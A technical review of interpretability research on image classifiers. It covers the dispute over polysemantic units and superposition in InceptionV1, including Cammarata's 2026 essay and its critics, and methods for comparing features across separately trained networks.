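The comparison by layer would also be an easier test for some of these methods than for the 2017 procedure. VITAL already optimises its images to match the activations of photographs in several layers, so a high score would partly reflect that objective. A diffusion model's images resemble photographs and would probably score well too, even if they included a cow that had no effect on the unit. Covering parts of the generated image and measuring the unit's activation again would be a more informative test for both.

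## The dispute over units with mixed responses, 2020 to 2026

When the optimised images for a unit show both cats and cars, the images may be misleading, or the unit may respond to both. Unit 55 of InceptionV1's mixed4e is the best-known case. The diverse images optimised for it in 2017 showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues concluded that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and that these share no subtle property. They called such units polysemantic.

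How common such units are affects how researchers can study a network. If every unit had one meaning, they could in principle work out what the network does by naming its units and following the weights between them. But a weight from unit 55 is ambiguous, because it could carry information about cats or cars. The AI company Anthropic (2023) cited this unit when it argued that single units are the wrong parts to study. In October 2026, one of the researchers who wrote *Zoom In* withdrew the example.

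### The car detector and the dog units

In the other well-known example from *Zoom In*, the car detector in mixed4c has positive weights to several units in mixed4d that seem mainly to detect dogs. The network had a clean car feature and then apparently mixed it with something else, so Olah and colleagues suspected that the mixing was useful to the network.

One proposed explanation for units with mixed responses was superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. A space with $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions is about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, or 0.04 for the 512 units of mixed4c, so features stored along them would interfere only slightly.

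A small example shows how a layer could use this. Suppose four units have to represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair of units. Cat faces activate units 1 and 2, car fronts activate units 1 and 3, and the other four features take the remaining pairs. Anyone who looks at unit 1 alone will find that it responds to three unrelated things. But a unit in the next layer can still detect cats by computing

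$$\text{cat}=\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-1)$$

For a cat, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are both 1, so the result is 1. For a car, $a_1$ is 1 and $a_2$ is 0, so the result is 0. The scheme fails if a car appears together with the feature that activates units 2 and 4. All four units are then active, and the next layer detects a cat that isn't there. Superposition therefore works only for features that rarely occur together, and Olah and colleagues thought cars and dogs met this condition.

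If a real network works like the example, researchers should find that the features sharing a unit look arbitrary, because it doesn't matter which ones are combined. They should also find weights in the next layer that combine the right units to recover each stored feature, because without those weights the feature is lost.

*Toy Models of Superposition* later showed that very small networks store more features than they have units when the features are rare. The direct evidence that InceptionV1 spread a feature in this way came from a single circuit.

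### Searching for unmixed features

If a layer stores clean features along overlapping directions, researchers should be able to find those directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, looked for them in convolutional networks. They scored interpretability with an automatic measure they had checked against human judgements, and found directions that scored higher than single units.

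The most common tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, and each entry of $f$ measures how strongly the feature in that direction is present. Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

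The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. A k-sparse autoencoder drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $f$ for each input.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b cover nearly all orientations but leave gaps. Several of the new directions found by the autoencoders responded to drawn curves at orientations inside those gaps. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units into parts that each appeared to have a single meaning.

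The study also found that a widely used PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly from the original in its normalisation layers. This changed the network's behaviour significantly, which could mislead anyone who used the copy to repeat such work.

The missing curve detectors are good evidence that single units don't give a complete list of a layer's features. They are weaker evidence for superposition in the sense of *Zoom In*. A curve oriented between the preferred orientations of two units should activate both a little, so a direction that blends the two will respond to it best. This blend isn't arbitrary, because the two units detect similar curves.

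### One continuous family of curves

Gaps between detectors raise the question of how many curve detectors there are. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, give an answer that makes the number unimportant. They describe an activation vector as a sum of a few points, each taken from a different low-dimensional surface, or manifold:

$$x=\sum_{i\in S}m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal{M}_i$$

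Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the image. The position of $m_i$ on its manifold represents a property of the concept, such as the angle of a curve. A sparse autoencoder can use only single directions, so it needs many of them to cover a manifold.

Their method, the block-sparse featuriser, learns groups of directions instead. It gives each group, or block, $g$ a short list of coordinates $z_g$, and decides whether the block is active by the length of that list alone. One of their three versions shrinks every block:

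$$z_g\;\leftarrow\;\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{\theta}{\lVert z_g\rVert}\Big)\,z_g$$

With $\theta=1$, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), which points the same way. A block shorter than 1 becomes zero. The method therefore limits how many concepts are active at once, but doesn't restrict the position within each concept. The other two versions keep a fixed number of the longest blocks, and one of those versions also requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular.

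In InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues found that the curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold. The simplest case shows how this can work. If the layer represents the orientation $\theta$ of a curve by the two coordinates $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, then all curves lie on a circle. A unit with preferred orientation $\theta_k$ can compute its activation from a weighted sum of the two:

$$a_k=\max\big(0,\;\cos\theta_k\cos\theta+\sin\theta_k\sin\theta-c\big)=\max\big(0,\;\cos(\theta-\theta_k)-c\big)$$

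With $c=0.8$, the unit is active for curves within about 37 degrees of its preferred orientation. The ten detectors would differ only in $\theta_k$. Further coordinates such as $\cos2\theta$ and $\sin2\theta$ would let a unit respond to a narrower range of orientations, and Fel and colleagues report such components, which they call Fourier modes. On this account, the units from 2020 and the directions from 2024 each cover part of the same loop, and an autoencoder with more directions would probably divide it into more parts.

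The loop is unsurprising, because turning a curve through 360 degrees moves the activation vector along a closed path whenever several detectors have overlapping preferred orientations. The rotation experiments of 2020 had already shown such an overlap. The new result is that the method found and grouped the family without any information about orientation.

The broader evidence for blocks comes from artificial activations and from DINOv3. Fel and colleagues built the artificial activations by adding up points from known manifolds, then measured how much of each manifold's variance a single block recovered. The three versions of the method scored between 0.93 and 0.97, against a best possible 0.99, while a k-sparse autoencoder scored about 0.53. Part of this advantage is expected, because they generated the data from the model that the method assumes. In DINOv3, blocks described the activations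 more compactly than single directions did, and most concepts needed two to four dimensions.

This picture still allows superposition, since manifolds can overlap just as directions can. But it removes one reason to believe in arbitrary mixtures. The curve detectors share a space because curves of similar orientation resemble each other.

### Cammarata's change of mind

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, *Curve Detectors* and *Structuring Sparsity*. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay that rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. He calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools.

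Cammarata accepts that the late layers of InceptionV1 are hard to interpret. When researchers first studied the last of them, mixed5b, they could interpret almost none of its units, which is consistent with the "nonsensical collages" in the 2017 appendix. He thinks the architecture overloads these layers and that weak visualisation tools make them look harder to interpret than they are.

His main evidence is a network retrained on the same data, at about the same size, with newer architectural features. He finds 99 to 100% of the units in its last layer easily interpretable, and describes the rest of the network as broadly legible without giving a percentage. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the new network is a ConvNeXt, which has skip connections.

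Skip connections could plausibly help by carrying information past a layer, which leaves its units free for new features. InceptionV1 has no skip connections, so each layer has to pass on everything that later layers need, and some of its units may do little more than carry old information. However, ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in many other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show which difference matters.

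Cammarata also trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that units in the smaller versions represented broader categories. A small network might have one unit for all cars, and a larger one several units for particular kinds of car. If superposition arises when a network has too few units, the smallest versions should instead have contained the most arbitrary mixtures. The finding agrees with *Network Dissection*, where units in a wider conv5 matched more distinct concepts.

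He also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, and the deep layers were messy again. He then followed some of the least legible units through training. By his account, they gradually came to respond to neighbouring features, a pattern he calls recursive generalisation. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), another Chinese report, gives the example of a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers that extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to green broccoli.

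Each step is reasonable, but a chain of such steps can connect almost any two things. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that viewers saw themes even in random directions. To show that these chains are meaningful, one would have to follow random mixtures of units through training in the same way and find that the resulting chains are less convincing.

### V shapes and front views

The new readings of the two examples from *Zoom In* are publicly available mainly through press reports. According to these reports, unit 55 of mixed4e detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards, and round shapes suppress it. Cat faces and car fronts both contain such a V. So do fox faces, some flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, which 雷峰网 reports also activate the unit.

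This is a better hypothesis than "cats and cars", because it makes predictions about things that are neither. The foxes in the diverse images of 2017 also fit it, but foxes look like cats in many ways, so the flames and water jets are stronger evidence.

Olah and colleagues had considered a shared property in 2020 and rejected it because the optimised images showed details such as eyes and whiskers. Cammarata attributes these details to the search, which can raise the activation further by adding whiskers and fur to the V because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. His team adjusted the penalties to keep the search close to the activations that real images produce, and the animal details became less prominent. The 2025 method VITAL uses a similar idea.

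The two sides are partly answering different questions. If whiskers appear because they raise the activation, the unit does respond to whiskers, at least in an image that already activates it far more strongly than any photograph does. Cammarata disputes that whiskers matter at ordinary levels of activation. Whether they do seems the more useful question for understanding how the network classifies photographs, but the answer depends on which levels count as ordinary.

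The response to round shapes adds less information than it seems to, because InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero. The next layer therefore receives the same zero whether a unit is strongly or slightly suppressed. The response helps to show which features the unit weights positively and negatively, but the unit does not pass it on to the rest of the network.

Researchers could settle much of this with drawn shapes, just as drawn curves helped to identify the curve detectors. They could measure how strongly unit 55 responds to a plain V without fur, eyes or headlights, and how much of its response to photographs of cats remains when the V is covered.

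Superposition requires later units that read the car back out of the dog units, as the cat detector did in the example with four units. Cammarata writes that in the car circuit "nothing reads that combination". He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published second example.

According to 雷峰网, his team traced gradients through the circuit and removed connections. They concluded that the supposed dog units detect left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera. Dogs dominate the optimised images because the training set has far more dogs than cars. The "facing forward" property then passes to later circuits for both cars and dogs.

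On that account, the units combine ordinary properties, just as an edge detector helps detect both windows and doors. Removing the units would help distinguish this account from superposition. If it is right, accuracy should fall much more for cars seen from the front than for cars seen from the side. If the units store "car" in general, accuracy should fall for both. The original car detector responds to windows above wheels, which are usually easier to see from the side, so it isn't obvious why it should feed units for front views.

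### Ten units in place of 480

Cammarata also tried to force superposition by reducing mixed3b from 480 channels to 10 and retraining InceptionV1 from scratch. The layer has no skip connection around it, so all information about the image must pass through those 10 channels to reach later layers.

According to 雷峰网 and DeepTech深科技, the ten units became broader, as units did in the small versions of the new network, but did not turn into random mixtures. One responded to curves and closed loops in general and seemed to replace the separate detectors for each orientation. Two others together detected round shapes.

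The test is the strongest part of his case because the result could have contradicted him. It rules out the idea that a crowded layer always fills up with unrelated features. But it may be too severe to test a more careful version of superposition. With ten units, two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$, and curves and edges occur in almost every photograph, so interference would be large and constant. *Toy Models of Superposition* found that small networks store extra features when those features are rare, so a network with ten units for very common features might be expected to drop some and merge others. With 120 units, the typical overlap would be 0.09, and merging and overlapping would be more evenly matched.

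The 300-fold range of sizes covers some of this middle ground, but the network has skip connections, so a crowded layer has to carry less.

雷峰网 also reports that features from a sparse autoencoder responded several times more broadly than the original units did, and concludes that much of what autoencoders have "disentangled" may be an artefact of the method. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because a broad feature can be real, and the curve directions of 2024 responded to drawn curves as expected of curve detectors. But the measurement does count against the assumption that an autoencoder's features are always cleaner than the units.

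### Objections, and the networks they concern

Most of the argument since October 2026 has been about language models. Cammarata estimates that in one of them, Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the "poles" (the positive or negative sides of a unit's response) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, gives three objections:

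- Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic idea of it.
- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

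Hilton's figure is about the largest language models and does not apply directly to an ImageNet classifier. The reason behind it may still apply, because naming every unit does not explain how thousands of them together produce the label "Siberian husky". Potts's description is too harsh for the work on images. Cammarata has put the retrained network online for others to browse, and the experiment with ten units had a result that he could not have decided in advance.

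According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda also objects that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This objection applies fully to image classifiers. Whether unit 55 is polysemantic depends on how broadly "readable" is defined. Someone who counts "things with a sharp V shape" as one meaning will call the unit clean, even though it is little help in determining whether the photograph contains a cat.

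According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question. Combinations do matter for the curve detectors, because although each of the ten has a clear meaning, a curve's exact orientation can only be determined from several of them together.

The technical studies that followed in November 2026 all measured language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, found that units are sparse and that short descriptions fit them and predict their behaviour. It also compared units with random directions, the kind of baseline that the image results need.

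inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied with measurements from 23 models. The share of units that a model needs for each word or word piece fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of units rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. So even if every unit is legible, a reader has more of them to follow in a larger network.

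One of these studies, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what a unit adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. One unit was active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about who wrote a Gospel, which have nothing in common except the answer "John". In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once. The same approach would work for unit 55, whose outgoing weights to mixed5a would show whether later units use it for cats, for cars, or for pointed shapes in general.

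### Who decides that a unit is interpretable

The figure of 99 to 100% is far higher than anything in earlier studies of image networks, but those studies used different rules.

| Units | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 of an AlexNet trained on Places (2017) | Raters accept a written description of the unit's top image patches | 76% of units |
| Units from nine networks (2023) | People choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more | About 80% correct answers |
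| Last layer of the retrained network (2026) | Cammarata finds the unit easily interpretable | 99–100% of units |

Only the second rule requires a prediction. In the other two, a person looks at images that activate the unit and decides whether they make sense together, and someone looking for a common theme has a good chance of finding one. Cammarata also knew which result would support his hypothesis, whereas the labeller in the blind labelling for *Curve Detectors* could not see the activations.

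As Cammarata writes, the share of units with one job also depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on "what you view as 'one thing'". He opposes a single standard for all units and asks readers to treat any such percentage as a rough indication. His remarks are about language models, but earlier results suggest the problem is just as serious for image models. Curves accounted for only 55% of the activity of one well-studied curve detector. In two ResNets, people's predictions became much worse when the test photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activation range instead of the very top.

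His team has used a stricter rule for language models. One AI agent writes a description of a unit, and another must write new text that activates the unit, using only that description. In a related test with 200 randomly chosen units, agents wrote examples that should activate the unit and similar ones that should not. Among the descriptions that could be tested, 76% of the examples meant to activate the unit did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others, DeepTech深科技 reports. For ConvNeXt, an image generator could produce the examples. If the description were "a flame in the shape of a V", a round flame could be the counterexample.

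DeepTech深科技 noted the day after publication that nobody had yet independently repeated the work, and the follow-up studies in November did not cover image classifiers. Two studies older than the essay are the closest thing to an outside check, and they suggest the opposite. In the 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, people found a ConvNeXt somewhat harder to interpret than InceptionV1, and in the automated survey of 2024, more accurate networks received lower scores.

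The two results need not contradict each other. The 2023 ConvNeXt had about 13 times as many weights as InceptionV1, whereas Cammarata compared networks of similar size. He also gives a percentage only for the last layer, which feeds directly into the class scores and is therefore where separating the classes is most useful.

The choice of units may matter even more. A ConvNeXt block takes the channels that run along the skip connections, expands them to four times as many hidden units, and adds the result back to the channels. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that in transformers, which have a similar structure, the skip-connection channels are under much more pressure to store many features than the hidden units are. She expects something like superposition in the channels but not in the hidden units. If the same holds for ConvNeXt,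 a study will find mixed responses if it samples the channels but not if it samples the hidden units.

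## Comparing networks feature by feature, 2015 to 2026

Whether a unit looks meaningful depends partly on the observer. A less subjective check is whether a second network, trained from a different random initialisation, develops a similar unit. *Zoom In* conjectured that features and circuits generally recur across networks, but gave only a few low-level examples. CKA can't test this, because a score of 0.8 doesn't show which features two layers share. Since 2015, researchers have also matched networks feature by feature, first using single units and later using learned directions.

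### Matching the units of separately trained AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks based on AlexNet from different random starts. Their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were almost the same, from 58.65% to 58.84%. For two of the networks, they computed the correlation between every unit $i$ in a layer of the first and every unit $j$ in the same layer of the second:

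$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the two activations for the same image at the same position, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation over the validation images.

They then paired the units in two ways. In the looser version, each unit is paired with the unit it correlates with most, so several units can share a partner. In the stricter version, every unit gets its own partner, and the pairing maximises the sum of the correlations.

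| Layer | Units | Units with a match above 0.5 | Lowest error when predicting units from the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 83% | 0.16 |
| conv2 | 256 | 63% | 0.34 |
| conv3 | 384 | 37% | 0.38 |
| conv4 | 384 | 8% | 0.42 |
| conv5 | 256 | 25% | 0.44 |

The best-matched units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network. In conv1, these included edge detectors at the same angle and detectors for patches of the same colour. The worst-matched conv1 units had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their closest match. Li and colleagues infer that such features are rare and that training doesn't always produce them.

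The decline towards conv4 may be partly due to sparser activity. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that the share of activations that are zero in AlexNet generally rises with depth. The correlation between two rarely active units depends on a few positions, so two dog-face detectors that peak at slightly different points on the face could correlate weakly. A shortage of possible partners can't explain the decline, because a conv4 unit has four times as many as a conv1 unit.

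One-to-one matching also fails if the networks divide a feature differently. In conv2, Li and colleagues found four units for green objects in one network and three in the other, so strict pairing leaves one of the four with an unrelated partner. More generally, suppose a unit in one network equals the sum of $k$ units in the other, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. Its correlation with each of them is

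$$c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With five such units, this is 0.45. The unit then counts as unmatched, although the second network contains exactly the same information.

To allow for such mixtures, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. They needed an average of 4.7 units to predict a conv1 unit and 2.5 to predict a conv2 unit, and these predictions were almost as accurate as those using all the units. The two networks therefore share some features unit by unit and others only as small groups of units.

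The predictions were poor for conv3 to conv5. The lowest errors in these layers were not far below 0.5, which is about the error with the strongest penalty, which probably removed almost all connections. However, the weights seem not to have been trained well enough. A prediction without a penalty can use any weights that a penalised one can, yet its error was higher in every layer than with a moderate penalty. The networks may therefore be more alike than the errors in the table suggest.

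### Units shared with image generators

All four AlexNets had the same architecture, data and task. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for units that recur even when all of these differ. They compared three image generators (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) with five networks that take images as input. One of the five was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, three had learned from images without labels, and one had learned from images paired with text. The method works as follows:

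1. Generate 1,600 images and record the activation map of every unit in the generator.
2. Run the same images through one of the other networks and record the maps of all its units, in every layer.
3. Bring each pair of maps to the same size and compute their correlation over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat this for the other networks and keep the generator units that have a partner in all of them.
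6. Group generator units that match each other, since several may respond to the same thing.

About 50 shared concepts usually remained. For the class "tench", a fish that people often hold up for the camera, the concepts included the fish, a person's head, hands and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone.

The generator also helps identify what a shared unit responds to. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues searched from several random starting points for generator inputs that reproduce a unit's activation map. One unit was active on a red hat, and the resulting images showed that it responds to red rather than to hats.

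The results are good evidence that some features arise without class labels and in very different architectures, but they are little help in estimating how common such features are. ResNet-50 has 22,720 channels after its ReLU steps, so 50 concepts may involve only a small part of the network. However, requiring a match in every network excludes many features that only some of them share. On the other hand, step 4 sets no minimum correlation, so some matches could be weak.

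Units can also match because they respond to the same context. In one image of a dog with no visible tongue, matched units in StyleGAN-XL and a ResNet-50 were both active where a tongue would normally be, so the networks may share a response to mouths rather than tongues.

A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), counted shared units in vision transformers with 80 million to 5 billion weights. This time, a pair counted only if each unit was the other's closest match. The number of matches grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of units and $\alpha$ was between 0.5 and 0.7. With $\alpha=0.6$, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many shared ones, so their share falls by about 60%. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, but here it worked on newer ones that generate an image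 in a single step.

Their explanation relies on superposition. The most important features each get their own unit and recur across networks, while each network mixes the rest in its own way. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, their model predicts that the number of shared units grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. But the model assumes superposition, so a good fit can't confirm that superposition is the cause. Larger networks might instead split broad features into narrower ones, with each network drawing the boundaries differently, which would also reduce the share of units that match.

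Another result supports their account more directly. An AI judge examined the images that most strongly activated each unit. In larger networks, it found a single theme in more of the matched units and in fewer of the unmatched ones.

### One set of features for several networks

Unit matching misses features spread over many units. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one sparse autoencoder on the final layers of three networks at once: a vision transformer (ViT) trained on ImageNet labels; DINOv2, which learned without labels; and SigLIP, which learned from images and text.

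Each network $i$ has its own encoder $E_i$ and its own set of directions $D_i$, but all three use the same list of 6,144 features. In each training step, the procedure picks one network at random, encodes its activations $A_i$ and tries to reconstruct the activations of all three. The error is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert A_j-E_i(A_i)\,D_j\rVert$$

If feature 100 stood for dogs in one network and cars in another, this error would be large, so training pushes each feature towards the same meaning across networks.

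To find out how widely the networks share each feature, Thasarathan and colleagues compared how often it is active in each network. If $p_i$ is network $i$'s share of all the occasions on which the feature is active, the score is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i$$

The score is 1 if the feature is equally common in all three networks, 0.63 if it is equally common in two and absent from the third, and 0 if it occurs in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, a second group scored around 0.6, and very few scored below 0.2.

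But this score would also be 1 for a feature that was active on different images in each network, as long as it was equally common in all three. Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often a feature was active in all three networks at the same place in the same image. This happened in 33% of the cases where it was active in the ViT, 34% for SigLIP and 27% for DINOv2. For about the 100 most important features, the figure was between 50% and 80%.

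They conclude that the most important features are also the most universal. For features that were active together at least 1,000 times, importance and the number of joint activations had a correlation of 0.89. Part of this correlation comes from how they calculated importance. They used a feature's average activation, and a feature that is active more often tends to have both a higher average and more joint activations.

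The few features specific to DINOv2 concerned geometry, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, tilted scenes and the top faces of boxes. That is plausible for a network trained to recognise the same picture from different crops. But the method's training objective rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of all three networks, so it is likely to miss many features specific to one.

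Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary autoencoder on each network. Only 38% of the shared features had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in the ViT's autoencoder, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's. The researchers suggest that joint training finds features that separate training misses. But two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starts might also learn different features, so the right baseline would be how often their features match.

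### Predicting one network's concepts from another

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, introduced a method, RSVC, that looks specifically for what one network has and another lacks. For a class such as "barbell", it compares the layers just before the class scores:

1. Collect the images that each network assigns to the class, cut each one into 16 patches, and enlarge the patches to full size.
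2. Run the patches through network 1 and write its activations $A_1$ as combinations of ten concepts, $A_1\approx U_1W_1$. Each row of $W_1$ is a direction, and each column of $U_1$ records how strongly one concept is present in every patch. Do the same for network 2.
3. Compute the concept strengths of both networks on the combined set of patches.
4. Fit weights $V$ that predict network 1's concepts from network 2's activations, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero:

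$$\min_{V}\;\frac1n\lVert A_2V-U_1\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1$$

5. On new images, correlate the predicted strength of each concept with its actual strength.
6. For concepts with a low correlation, look at the patches where the prediction was much too high or much too low.

Step 6 matters because two networks can respond most strongly to the same patches but respond differently to the rest. A concept is usually illustrated with its top few patches, which would then look the same for both networks.

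Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained two small ResNets on photographs of birds. In one training set, a pink square appeared on 70% of the images of common eiders, and in the other it appeared on half of all images regardless of species. The first network developed a concept for the square, but this concept could not be predicted from the second network's activations (the correlation was about zero). The first network's concepts for the eider's black and white plumage and for the water behind the bird were still easy to predict.

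They then compared four pairs of networks: ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer (ViT-S), ViT-S with a larger one, and two transformers pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned on birds. Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6. In every pair except the last, some concepts were important to one network's decisions but the other network predicted them poorly.

One of these was a ResNet-50 concept for hands and arms lifting a barbell. The predictions from ViT-S were too high for patches with weight plates and too low for patches with people around the equipment. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights, but the result shows only that a sparse weighted sum of its final activations doesn't reproduce the concept. ViT-S was also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, so the architecture may not explain the difference.

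### Do unique concepts explain different behaviour?

A concept that the other network can't predict may still have no effect on the classification. To test this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one column of $U_1$ with the strengths predicted from network 2. They rebuilt network 1's activations from the altered table and passed them to network 1's classifier. As a control, they used strengths predicted from network 1 itself, because even these predictions aren't perfect.

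The worse network 2's prediction was compared with the control, the more the rebuilt activations changed. The class scores also changed, but only if the concept was important to network 1, and in those cases the predicted class changed more often too.

The test shows that some poorly predicted concepts matter to the network that has them, but not that they explain why the two networks give different answers, because it doesn't use network 2's answers. One could take photographs on which the networks disagree and check whether replacing a poorly predicted concept in network 1 makes it switch to network 2's answer. If it usually did, and replacing other equally important concepts did not, the poorly predicted concept would be a good explanation for the disagreement.

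### Are early layers more alike than late ones?

The universality conjecture applies to early and late layers alike, but the evidence for it is stronger in early layers. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared final layers in detail, and also compared many layers of each network with a quicker method that finds each concept's highest correlation with any concept in the other network. For all four pairs of networks, the average of these correlations was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly at the end.

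Li and colleagues' study predates the use of CKA on networks, so the table's CKA evidence comes from the 2021 maps by Raghu and colleagues.

| Method | Networks | Most alike | Least alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching within a layer | Two AlexNets | conv1 | conv4, with some recovery at conv5 |
| Closest matches in any layer (2026) | Transformers and image generators | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |
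| Concept matching | Four pairs of ResNets and transformers | Early layers | Later layers, with a slight rise at the end |
| CKA | ResNet-50 and transformers | Lower layers | Highest transformer layers |

Early layers are more alike across networks than most later layers, according to three of the four methods. The architecture probably explains part of this. AlexNet's conv1 units respond to patches so small that few patterns in them are useful, so separate networks are likely to learn the same ones. Ten concepts may also capture little more than colour and contrast in an early layer, and even untrained networks could share those. Running the concept comparison on untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from training.

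The methods' results differ most in the middle layers. Only 8% of AlexNet's conv4 units had a match, compared with 63% in conv2, but when Lenc and Vedaldi stitched two similar ImageNet networks together, the error was 46% at both layers. Unit matching misses mixtures of units, which a stitching layer can recombine. Stitching tests only for what the upper layers need, so it would work even if the two conv4 layers differed in many features that hardly affect the predicted class. The networks can therefore have mostly different conv4 units and still hold much the same useful information.

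Concept matching and CKA also disagree about the last layers, where concept matching shows a slight rise and CKA shows none for the transformer. Concept matching averages a ResNet's activations over positions and uses only the class token of a transformer, which discards location. CKA on the full grid includes location, which standard transformers preserve better than ResNets in their last layers. Concept matching also analyses one class at a time and weights all ten concepts equally, whereas CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most across all the images.

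This difference in weighting could affect any layer. In conv2, one of the four AlexNets had a unit for horizontal lines with an average activation of 121.8, while similar units in two of the others averaged about 27. These units can still correlate perfectly, but the difference in strength would lower CKA, as tripling one unit did in the earlier example.

The 2026 count of shared units showed no consistent pattern because it does not account for depth or the size of the correlation. A unit can be matched with a unit in any layer, and a pair with a correlation of 0.3 counts as much as one with 0.9. If matches became weaker with depth, as they do in AlexNet, the count might not change. The count also used transformers, where the pattern could really be different.

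The universality conjecture therefore has good support for single units in AlexNet's first layer but little in conv4, even between networks with the same architecture and training data. Support in later layers is stronger if a feature can be a mixture of units, since most final-layer concepts in the RSVC comparisons were at least moderately predictable from the other network. The conjecture's claim about circuits remains largely untested, because all these methods compare activations rather than the weights that produce them.
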